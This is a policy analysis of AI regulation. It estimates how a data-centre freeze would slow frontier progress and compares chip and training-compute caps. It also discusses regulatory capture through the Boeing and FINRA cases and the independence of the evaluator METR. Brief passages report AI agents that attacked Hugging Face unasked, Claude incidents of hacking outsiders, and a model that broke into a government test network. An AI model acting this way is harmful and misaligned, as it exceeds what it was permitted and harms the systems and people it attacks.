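The hardware figure is realistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew from the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 to 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, or roughly fourfold each year. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown slightly faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI.

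The efficiency figure is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. Earlier estimates clustered around 3, and Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the figure might be 60, based on tracking the least compute that any model has needed to match an existing level of capability.

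| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute if hardware grows 4× | Growth if hardware is frozen | Share of the former rate | Time for a former year's progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 2× | 33% | 36 months |
| 3× | 12× | 3× | 44% | 27 months |
| 10× | 40× | 10× | 62% | 19 months |
| 50× | 200× | 50× | 74% | 16 months |

On Epoch's best guess, a complete hardware freeze would cut the rate of progress by 38%, not 56%. That is still large compared with the slowdown of about 16% that Amodei's 90-day waiting period would cause for a developer in the milder of the earlier examples.

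A freeze would slow progress less if hardware growth was going to slow down anyway. Epoch AI expects this within a few years, because OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the world's stock of chips and will eventually run out of capacity to rent from others. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If developers' hardware grew only that fast, and efficiency still rose tenfold a year, a freeze would cut the rate of progress by 28%.

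### How developers could grow without building

The table assumes that training compute stops growing on the day the freeze begins, but a developer could keep increasing its training compute for some time without building a new data centre.

A company whose data centres were limited could still give its researchers more compute by using chips that now serve customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly in 2025 between serving users and research and development. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers. If OpenAI raised the research share from a half to two thirds, its researchers would have a third more compute, equal to about ten weeks of growth at the pace before the limit. Moving all of its compute to research would double what the researchers have, but the company could no longer serve customers.

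A developer could also make its final training run larger by doing fewer experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 but only about $500 million on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. That budget could fund a much larger final run, but the developer would know less beforehand about whether it would work.

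Other companies' chips are a larger source of extra compute. The five best-equipped frontier developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic used only 15–20% of it between them, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest went to running smaller companies' models, recommending videos and choosing advertisements. If OpenAI and Anthropic outbid other users and raised their joint share from 20% to 40%, they would double their compute, which would take six months at their recent rate of growth. Anthropic has already agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year.

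Replacing old chips would add more. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an H100 needs about 1,453 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. A newer GB200 needs 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. A hall with 100 megawatts for computing could therefore hold about 69,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to do the work of 121,000. The swap would provide 76% more computing from the same electricity supply, though an older hall might need new cooling first. OpenAI has less to gain from this swap and would have to wait for the next generation of chips, because the GB200's generation already supplied most of its computing power by the end of 2025.

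New York's order targets permits for new sites, so it seems to allow operators to install newer chips in existing data centres. The Sanders bill probably prohibits this, because it bars "upgrading" and counts server racks as part of a data centre. But the bill doesn't define an upgrade. A hall with tens of thousands of chips always has some broken ones, and an operator might argue that replacing a broken H100 with a GB200 is a repair.

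State freezes are a weak limit on AI because a model trained in Ohio works just as well in Albany. Smith makes this point in Noahpinion, arguing that a few state bans would not affect AI progress at all. Sid Jha of the climate-risk company Arbol told Higgins that data centres would "just move to the states with more favorable regulations". Texas used to be the obvious place for them to go, so its pause mattered beyond the state. If Hinojosa keeps her promise, some projects will look further away, and finding new land and a new grid connection may delay them by a year or more, even if they end up somewhere with more favourable rules.

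A national freeze would push construction abroad. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this with an export ban, which would cover most of the world because few countries, if any, require both government approval of every AI product and the bill's protections for workers. The bill would therefore keep American chips out of new data centres at home and in most other countries. This would affect a large supply of chips. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal in computing power to 2 million H100s, by Epoch AI's count, which is more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Foreign companies that couldn't buy American chips would have a strong reason to buy chips made elsewhere.

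All these reserves run out. If OpenAI and Anthropic doubled their share of the world's chips and each gave its researchers a one-third larger share of its own chips, their research compute would grow about 2.7 times, which is roughly eight months of growth at the old rate. A national freeze would therefore have little effect on frontier training in its first months and a much larger one by its third year. The Texas grid pause works faster than a halt on new permits because it can leave a finished data hall without power.

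### Whether better methods need more chips

The calculation treats hardware and efficiency as independent. If researchers need more hardware to find better methods, a freeze would slow efficiency gains too, and the table would understate its effect.

There is good evidence that some methods bring large gains only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10¹⁵ FLOP of training and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend to 10²³ FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Most of this gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

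On this account, much of the apparent progress from new discoveries comes from a few old ones that become more valuable as companies buy more chips. If companies stopped adding chips, the gain from those discoveries would stop growing. The weak point is the figure for 10²³ FLOP, because the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP and the figure assumes that the trend continues across a further factor of 100,000.

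*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme model of how compute could limit progress. In the model, capability is the quality of the algorithms, *A*, multiplied by training compute, *T*, but it can't exceed *T*² because beyond that point the developer lacks the compute to exploit better algorithms. If *T* is 10 and *A* is 5, capability is 50. Better algorithms can double it to 100, but then progress stops until *T* rises, even if research is fully automated.

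A less drastic explanation in the same paper is that researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they knew that more compute was coming. Under a freeze, they would look for methods that improve a model of fixed size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) shows that such methods exist. In its experiments on small language models, combining improvements that work at any scale gave up to 3.5 times the efficiency. But that gain came from several years of inventions, so it doesn't show that such methods could replace those that suit large scale.

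Experiments need compute too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in pretraining their models, and estimated the hardware needed to develop each one. About half could have been developed on eight H100s, which fit in a single server. A quarter needed negligible compute, because they computed the same result faster and could be checked without training a model.

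The amount of hardware used to develop a typical innovation has roughly doubled every year. If that continued, a typical innovation would need about 1,000 H100s in 2028. OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 could support about 1,700 such projects at once. On these numbers, a freeze on new data centres would hardly constrain research, and Barnett concludes that even much tighter limits on compute are unlikely to slow it dramatically.

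Barnett's method misses a lot, however, as the paper acknowledges. It counts published experiments and leaves out those that failed. It also leaves out most of the later checks on whether an idea still helps in a very large model. OpenAI's $4.5 billion of other R&D spending in 2024 suggests how much that omission can matter. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. The catalogue also excludes reinforcement learning and everything that the leading American companies keep secret.

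Using AI models to do research might weaken limits on data centres by speeding up progress without larger training runs. METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence that it can. But the models doing the research also need chips. According to Epoch AI, the value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. If the amount of hardware were frozen, those agents would soon compete with experiments and paying customers for the same machines.

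AI models would also get cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of given ability by about a factor of three each year. After a year, the same chips could run about three times as many equally capable agents.

A freeze would probably slow the search for better methods without stopping it. If it halved the logarithmic rate of improvement, a tenfold annual gain in efficiency would fall to 3.2-fold. The rate of overall progress would then fall by 69%, compared with 38% if efficiency kept improving tenfold a year. The halving is only an assumption, but some slowdown is more plausible than none. Better data could make the slowdown smaller. Epoch AI attributes a good deal of recent progress to better data, and notes that capabilities have lately improved without much growth in training compute.

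### A brake that tests nothing

A freeze would not require a company to show anyone its models. Heron's developer could release Heron with the flaw in its safeguards, keep a more dangerous model for internal use and train the next one on the machines it already has. A shortage of chips also does little to prevent misuse. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 of computing to break into the British government's test network, and a criminal could still afford that if a shortage raised prices several times over.

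A shortage of chips would do more to limit dangers that depend on how many AI agents are running. A developer with a fixed stock of chips can run only so many agents at once, whether they are doing research or, like those that attacked Hugging Face, doing something nobody asked them to do. More efficient methods would raise that limit each year, but it would rise more slowly than if new data centres were also being built.

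Supporters of the Sanders bill can answer that the freeze is supposed to end with a law that does require models to be examined. Companies that have mostly offered voluntary testing would need Congress to pass that law, so they would have a strong reason to negotiate quickly. OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 spending, and the owners of half-built data centres would lose money every day the freeze lasted.

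Congress would have to pass the freeze before it could be used as a bargaining tool. A Congress willing to stop the country's largest building boom would probably also be willing to require tests of frontier models directly, which is less costly and more popular with the companies. The bill also ties the freeze to too many issues. Even if the developers accepted a strict testing law, the freeze would continue until Congress had also settled job losses, wealth-sharing, electricity prices and union labour. A company gets no relief for conceding on one issue, so it has little reason to concede on any of them early. A narrower bill that lifted the freeze in exchange for pre-release review of frontier models would be a much better bargaining tool.

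State freezes don't depend on Congress, and enough of them could make the industry want a federal deal. So far, New York is writing rules on power and water, and Abbott's audit covered electricity, water, tax breaks, ownership and effects on neighbours. But a developer could comply with both without submitting any model to an outside tester.

The source of the public's anger therefore matters. Amodei wrote in June that he saw hostility to data centres as "largely a symbol or outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI". He thinks AI companies should cover any electricity rate increases they cause, as Anthropic has pledged to do, and that the country should discuss jobs and incomes directly.

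The polls partly support Amodei's view that opposition to data centres is a stand-in for something else. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, 18% named water, 18% energy consumption and 15% higher utility bills, which are all complaints about the buildings. But 65% of voters in a Marquette survey also called AI a bad thing for society, and the fall in support within a single year is hard to explain by water and noise alone. Amodei has an interest in this view because his company needs data centres, but it is also uncomfortable for the industry. If he is right, paying people's utility bills won't be enough to end the opposition, and politicians who want a regulator can appeal to a large and angry constituency. Companies could end the freezes by paying those bills, with no effect on AI policy, only if the bills are people's main objection.

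### Counting chips and limiting their use

Compute is still the easiest part of AI for a government to regulate. A new algorithm can be sent by email, but 1.9 gigawatts of equipment is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as about 1.5 million American homes. Epoch used OpenAI's published power figures and Nvidia's sales to estimate that OpenAI had between 1.25 million and 2.2 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025. An official with the right to see invoices could make a far more accurate estimate. There are also few large developers and few firms that make their chips.

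The Sanders bill would have the energy secretary publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, backed by inspections and subpoenas. The reports would cover water, energy, emissions, noise, wages and subsidies, but not how much computing each site does, for which developer, or how much of it goes to training. Adding those items would cost almost nothing, and a regulator of frontier AI would want them whether or not data centre construction stopped.

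A building limit is also the least targeted restraint on compute. It restricts advertising companies as well as frontier developers, and it does not affect chips already installed. Chip controls apply to the hardware and can still apply after it crosses a border, so a government can deny chips to one buyer while others keep expanding. The United States uses them mainly against China. Smugglers evade them, and Epoch AI found a pattern in trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia. Export controls do not slow frontier development in the United States, because American developers can still buy as many chips as they can afford.

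A cap on training compute would directly limit the activity that causes concern. The government could forbid training runs above, for example, 10²⁷ FLOP and still let companies build unlimited data centres to serve customers. The cap would constrain developers from the first day, because they would have no reserves to use up. Enforcing it would require inspectors who could see what the chips were doing. Like the compute thresholds in the 2026 proposals, the cap would also become less effective as methods improved. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the government would have to divide the cap by ten every year to hold capability steady, and within a few years the cap would apply to companies that nobody now considers frontier developers.

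Barnett also considers caps on the research stage, which could limit either the operations a developer performs or the hardware it may own. A cap on operations might be 10²¹ FLOP a month, about what a single modern chip can do in that time. A cap on hardware might allow five H100s. Limits this low would ban frontier AI rather than regulate it, but much research on methods could continue. Barnett also suspects that strict caps would push researchers towards innovations that need less compute. These would spread to people whom no inspector is watching, so restricting hardware for a long time could make compute a less effective means of controlling AI than it is today.

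### What a freeze would cost

In Noahpinion, Smith objects that a nationwide ban on data-centre construction would stop the main driver of American growth, put many people out of work and damage retirement savings. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, equal to about 3% of American GDP, according to Epoch AI. More than half of the world's AI compute was outside the top five developers at the end of 2025. A ban would therefore impose much of its cost on companies that don't develop frontier AI, most of which a cap on training would spare.

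He nevertheless favours limits in the long run, for a reason unrelated to dangerous models. Even if AI becomes better than people at everything, compute will be limited, so it will be profitable to leave some jobs to people. But people and AI both need energy. If AI becomes valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price until ordinary people can't afford fuel or food. Smith would guard against this by redistributing income from AI or reserving enough resources for human use. He dismisses the worry about data centres' water use, because they mostly recycle it, but takes their power use seriously, because they already consume more than 7% of American electricity.

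This is a good argument for deciding how much of the country's energy AI may use. It gives no reason to prefer a sudden halt to a gradual limit, and a government could meet the concern by making data centre operators pay for new power stations. It also doesn't concern what a model can do, so someone worried about Heron would need a separate policy even if Smith's limits were in place.

City Journal's *Worried About AI?* (2026) claims that slowing frontier development will take more computing power, not less. This claim has some merit, because evaluators have to run a model many times to find out what it can do, companies use AI to monitor other AI, and safety researchers need to train their own models. If chips were scarce, this work would compete for them with products and new models, and a company under commercial pressure might cut it first.

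But more data centres wouldn't by themselves produce more safety work. In the two years when OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold, nothing required the company to give evaluators a fixed share of it, and most new capacity can train a stronger model as easily as it can test one. Slowing down also frees compute for other work, including safety research, as it did when Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. City Journal's claim would be much stronger if owners had to reserve the new capacity for testing, monitoring and safety research. A moratorium could exempt data centres reserved for this work, but the Sanders bill does not.

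## Industry and political influence over the regulator

Officials need expertise, computing power and access to judge a frontier model, and the companies they would be judging control most of these. A regulator that depends on an industry this much may come to serve it, which economists call regulatory capture. A freeze on data centres would require less help from the industry, because officials can enforce it by looking for building sites.

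### How capture works

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of industry influence over regulators in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because a government can do things they can't, such as keep out new competitors. A few firms share the gain, and the cost is spread over many people who each have little reason to object. If a rule costs each of 100 million customers $2 a year, hardly any of them will write to Congress about it, but the firms that benefit have $200 million a year to fight for.

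The simplest advantage regulation would give large frontier AI companies comes from fixed costs. Suppose audits, risk reports and compliance staff cost every covered developer $20 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million, the threshold in Anthropic's June framework, would spend 4%, which could be most of its profit.

Many of the regulator's testers would come from the AI companies, and testers who hope to return at several times the salary would have a reason not to antagonize those companies.

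Incumbents can shape the tests without asking for favours. Suppose the regulator consults Heron's developer, and its engineers honestly recommend that every developer be able to switch off its model within an hour. Heron would pass because it runs on the company's own servers, but every open-weight model would fail, even one too weak to hurt anybody, because its developer can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The rule might be good for very dangerous models, but it would also remove the company's cheapest competitors.

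For more than a year, Sacks has accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that in October 2025 he said Jack Clark was concealing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In a post of 13 September 2026 (reproduced in Townhall, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duopoly at the frontier and want friendly evaluators to police competitors who haven't reached it. By November he was objecting mainly to fixed costs, an argument VandeHei and Allen sum up as rules that giants can afford and start-ups can't.

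The usual reply is that the rules would bind only a few very large developers. This is a good answer for a five-person start-up, which would fall far below the thresholds in Anthropic's framework, but a weaker one for a company trying to become the sixth or seventh frontier developer. Such a company would take on the whole $20 million at once when its revenue passed $500 million, and might sell itself to a larger rival instead. Legislators could soften this by phasing in the duties.

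The law would also affect companies that never file a report. Customers would bear part of the cost of compliance through higher prices, and a security firm would wait longer for a model that could help it find flaws. If strict tests persuaded a developer to stop publishing its weights, businesses that customise its models would lose the models they build on. Banks and insurers might start asking every AI supplier for the certificate that the law required only of frontier developers. This last effect is speculative, but it is the most likely way for Sacks's complaint about small custom models to come true under a law that exempts them.

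### Boeing and the FAA

The FAA, which Amodei takes as his model, lets a manufacturer's employees do much of the agency's checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, flight-control software that relied on one sensor at a time, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing never gave the FAA that result. In a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did checks on the FAA's behalf, 39% of those who answered said they had perceived potential "undue pressure". The committee also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against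 the agency's own engineers over rudder cable protection on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787.

The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful during development without submitting certification documents that detailed the change. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers told the inspector general they did not.

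The Boeing case is strong evidence that an agency with a veto can fail to use it because it bases its judgment on what the company chooses to show it. A new AI regulator would know far less about frontier models than the FAA, after 60 years, knew about aircraft. Anthropic's framework also starts with developers testing their own products. Its independent evaluators are an improvement on Boeing's arrangement because they don't work for the developer, but only if they can find the equivalent of the simulator result without being told where to look.

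The FAA used the same system of delegation between March 2009 and the end of 2018, when accidents on scheduled US airlines killed one passenger, so the crashes don't show that the agency was useless or that delegation always fails. After the crashes, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it at makers of large aircraft, and created penalties for supervisors who interfere with them.

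### FINRA and the Stanford fraud

Allen Stanford ran one of the largest frauds in American history through a brokerage supervised by NASD, FINRA's predecessor. He sold about $7 billion of certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua and paid earlier investors with later investors' money. A special committee of FINRA's board reported in 2009 that at least five sources had warned NASD between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be fraudulent. NASD's staff didn't investigate the fraud properly, partly because they doubted that the certificates were securities and therefore within their jurisdiction.

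The SEC, a government agency, did no better than the industry-funded NASD, so the case is weak evidence against industry funding. The SEC's inspector general found in 2010 that SEC examiners in Fort Worth had suspected a Ponzi scheme since 1997. The case is better evidence that a regulator's staff may hesitate to act when a problem seems to fall outside its scope. If Hassabis's Standards Body covered only models awaiting release, its staff might hesitate in the same way if an employee warned them about a dangerous model that a company was using internally.

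Nguyen and colleagues suggest the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis as a closer parallel for companies that pay their own evaluators. The banks that issued mortgage securities chose the agency and paid its fee, so a strict agency risked losing business to a lenient one. The federal Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. An AI developer has the same leverage over an evaluator it can replace.

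### Whether METR is independent

METR has more access to Anthropic than any other evaluator. In his September post, Sacks told the companies to stop calling it independent when it was "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". His charge covers money, personal ties and access, and the evidence on each differs greatly.

Donations fund most of METR's work. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It does use "significant free tokens", meaning the companies let it run their models without charge. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that METR raised $71 million in six months, so it has little need for a fee from Anthropic.

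Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, made a more elaborate allegation. He claimed that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without verifying it. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. The head of Coefficient Giving wrote that the shares did not literally go to his organisation. METR names neither organisation among its donors, though its list is incomplete. Even if Bass were right, this would be a much weaker conflict than a fee from the company under review. METR could largely settle the matter by publishing how much it receives from each donor with a stake in an AI developer.

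The staff of METR, an AI evaluator, includes former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at the last two. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. This is a reasonable standard to aim for, but almost everyone who can do this work has worked or studied with people at the companies, so applying it strictly today might leave very few qualified evaluators.

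Companies have more leverage over evaluators through control of access than through money or friendship. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no cash from Anthropic, but it can't do embedded work without Anthropic's laptops, data and continued permission.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company could drop out silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. METR wrote that its need for good relations with the companies affected this design and some later decisions. It didn't challenge every redaction, it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment.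 METR still stood by the report's conclusions.

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR and the non-profit Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both groups said the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted their report. They praised the access they eventually got, but they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their third visit, after they had pointed out gaps.

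Reuters also reported, citing two unnamed sources, that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Amodei had said the month before that evaluators should publish key findings without such control. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. Ten days later Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's findings.

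The companies have a real interest in secrecy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that the company had "redacted a lot" of METR's November study of its research. He said that explaining exactly what was speeding up the work would have helped competitors and also shown others how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, so outsiders find it hard to tell whether a redaction was made for safety or for profit. One measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets but make each evaluator more dependent on a single company.

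METR has nevertheless published findings that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, such as its criticism of the February risk report and its November estimate of the company's speed-up, which came out as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. A captured evaluator would probably have avoided publishing either. The evidence points to a narrower problem than capture, in which METR reaches its own conclusions but fear of losing access affects what it leaves out.

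More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a public letter asking that evaluators have broad access, control over their findings, and protection from retaliation. METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. If a law guaranteed these things, an evaluator could keep its job even after losing a company's goodwill. Resolving Gyges's other main objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, would also require a legal guarantee.

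### Control by politicians

A regulator that is independent of industry can still be influenced by the White House. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to guard against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", both of which Anthropic has reason to worry about.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, The Next Web reported. Congress created the designation to guard against sabotage and spying by foreign adversaries, and it lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts. Federal courts have disagreed about whether its use against Anthropic was lawful.

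Officials used a security power against a developer that had refused their terms, and they didn't need an AI regulator to do it. The government could argue that an army shouldn't let a supplier decide how it fights, but the dispute wasn't about whether Claude had failed a safety test.

A power to block releases would give officials more leverage, because the Pentagon is only one customer, while a blocked model couldn't be sold anywhere in the American market. An official who wanted Anthropic to drop its conditions could keep finding fault with its next model until it did. Under Anthropic's framework, the official would have to point to one of four catastrophic risks, treat equally capable models alike and defend the decision before a judge. These protections would make crude retaliation difficult, but they would work less well if the evidence was classified or if a company quietly gave in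 to avoid a delay. They also wouldn't stop the Pentagon from using its purchasing power again.

The regulator could also show favouritism by being lenient. If it passed a dangerous model because the developer had friends in the White House, the developer wouldn't appeal, and nobody else would have the test results needed to challenge the approval. The public would need some protection besides Amodei's fast-track court review, which protects companies from unfair refusals.

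Secrecy makes this harder. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body with early access to every frontier model would become a prime target for spies, and that some of its findings would be national security secrets. If the intelligence agencies took control to protect those secrets, the public might learn nothing. The group proposes letting a small team with security clearances pass on information about threats, but not write the tests. Ratings would be public, detailed findings would go to the developer in confidence, and only the specifics of dangerous abilities would be classified. The group wants these categories settled before the first secret finding, because classification tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

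Amodei's June essay also warns that governments could use AI for surveillance on a new scale or build autonomous armies that obey unlawful orders. A regulator would receive the strongest models before anyone else outside the companies. The law should therefore bar officials from using a submitted model for anything except testing and agreed defensive work.

### Money, sacrifices and motives

Anthropic and OpenAI stand to gain from some kinds of regulation. According to Voice of Sikkim's summary of an Associated Press story, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook suggested that expensive safety requirements could keep out smaller competitors and make the big laboratories look like more dependable investments. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, and private investors valued it at $965 billion in May. If credible oversight raised that value by 1%, the gain would be nearly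 $10 billion, hundreds of times the $20 million compliance bill in the earlier example.

Sacks also suspects that the developers want an official approval process to replace product liability, because a company whose model enabled a devastating cyberattack could face enormous claims. He thinks slowing down after the Hugging Face attack was simply good business, since customers want predictable models.

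AI companies and their leaders have funded both sides of the debate over regulation, which complicates the claim that the industry is buying its own regulator. Anthropic and OpenAI each reported spending roughly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, while Meta, which has been much less supportive of binding rules, reported about $26 million. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Leading the Future, a political network that opposes strict state rules, began in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, some from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman has since co-signed OpenAI's call for limits on superintelligence, so either his views or his idea of a good rule must differ from what his support for the network suggested.

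A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its sincerity than its leaders' essays. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes an exchange in which Amodei listed Anthropic's sacrifices, including delaying Mythos, filtering biological questions aggressively, refusing to sell to companies based in China, backing export controls and fighting the Pentagon. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each one. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to act.

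Amodei was answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had his own list of Anthropic's actions. The company has made deals for $500 billion of computing power and spends heavily on automating AI research. It dropped its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. It also told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, but later withdrew that claim.

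Both lists can be accurate if the company's leaders believe in the danger and also want to beat their competitors. Albergotti, who covers technology for Semafor, concluded in 2025 that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agreed that Anthropic's employees are sincere but called the company hypocritical for building AI anyway.

A legislator can learn very little about a proposal's effects from the motive behind it. If a veto would keep Heron off the market until someone repaired it, the veto would do so whether Amodei wanted to save lives or raise the share price. Sincere people also write bad laws. Sacks could be suspected of self-interest too, since he is a venture capitalist and venture capitalists fund the start-ups he says regulation would hurt, but his arithmetic about fixed costs would still be correct.

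A company's motives can help readers decide which clauses of its proposal to examine most closely. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors. The Baptists made the public argument, while the bootleggers cared about the details. In AI regulation, the details include who chooses the evaluator, how much evidence officials need before they can act, and which state laws would be displaced. Calvin's list also includes Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which in his view would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a model while displacing significant parts of state law. Mowshowitz doesn't think the bill would clearly be better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would displace. Anthropic's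 interests differ most from the public's in the clauses on blocking models and displacing state law, so those clauses deserve more attention than Amodei's sincerity.

### Keeping the regulator independent

A board with a public majority, like FINRA's, is the most familiar protection against industry influence. Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which public members acquire new interests and the board gradually moves away from the public's priorities. The distinguished scientists Hassabis has in mind could easily acquire such interests, since AI companies want them as advisers and shareholders. Checking each member's investments and paid work every year would catch more of these interests than a single check on appointment.

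Nguyen and colleagues don't think board seats are enough, so they would separate the writing of standards from the testing and keep industry money out of the standards. But the testers they chose could still be challenged over their funding, as could most organisations that know this field. RAND has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, so Bass could make much the same complaint about RAND as he does about METR. The Center for Democracy & Technology takes donations from technology companies.

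A compulsory levy would be better than gifts from companies or philanthropists, because the payer couldn't withdraw it after a bad review. If covered developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, about what the House draft implied for CAISI. A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay $500,000, the same share of revenue as its largest rival. Nguyen and colleagues would still object to using this money for standards, but a levy fixed by law gives a company far less influence than a voluntary grant. A levy would also make it harder for a hostile president to cut off the regulator's funding, if Congress let the regulator spend the money without a new vote each year.

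Companies must not be able to choose which regulator collects the levy. Before the financial crisis, American lenders could choose among federal supervisors that were funded by the lenders' fees. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007, and Congress abolished that office after the crash. Amodei's "regulatory markets" would encourage AI companies to shop for evaluators in the same way unless the government assigned the private evaluators. Anthropic proposes random assignment only for high-stakes cases, but nearly all cases involving frontier AI seem to be high-stakes.

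Rules on leaving the regulator for an AI company would deal with the tester who hopes for a job offer. Federal law already forbids a bank's senior examiner to take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving the agency. A year's wait would matter more in AI, because the tester's inside knowledge would be several models out of date by the end of it. It would also deter some of the experts a regulator most needs, so the agency would have to pay them well. Nguyen and colleagues want scholarships in return for public service, and careers stable enough that evaluators don't treat the work as preparation for a job at a frontier company. People who join the regulator from an AI company should sell their shares in it first, which will be much easier for Anthropic's employees once its shares trade on a stock exchange.

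Publication is the least expensive of these safeguards and the only one that protects against pressure from both companies and politicians. The regulator could publish each decision with its reasons, keeping the test questions and dangerous details secret. It should also disclose when a manager overrules the technical staff, as FAA managers did for Boeing, and when a company or the White House has asked for a particular result. An official could still call a tester privately, but the tester would be legally required to document the call.

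## Statutory authority, state law and liability

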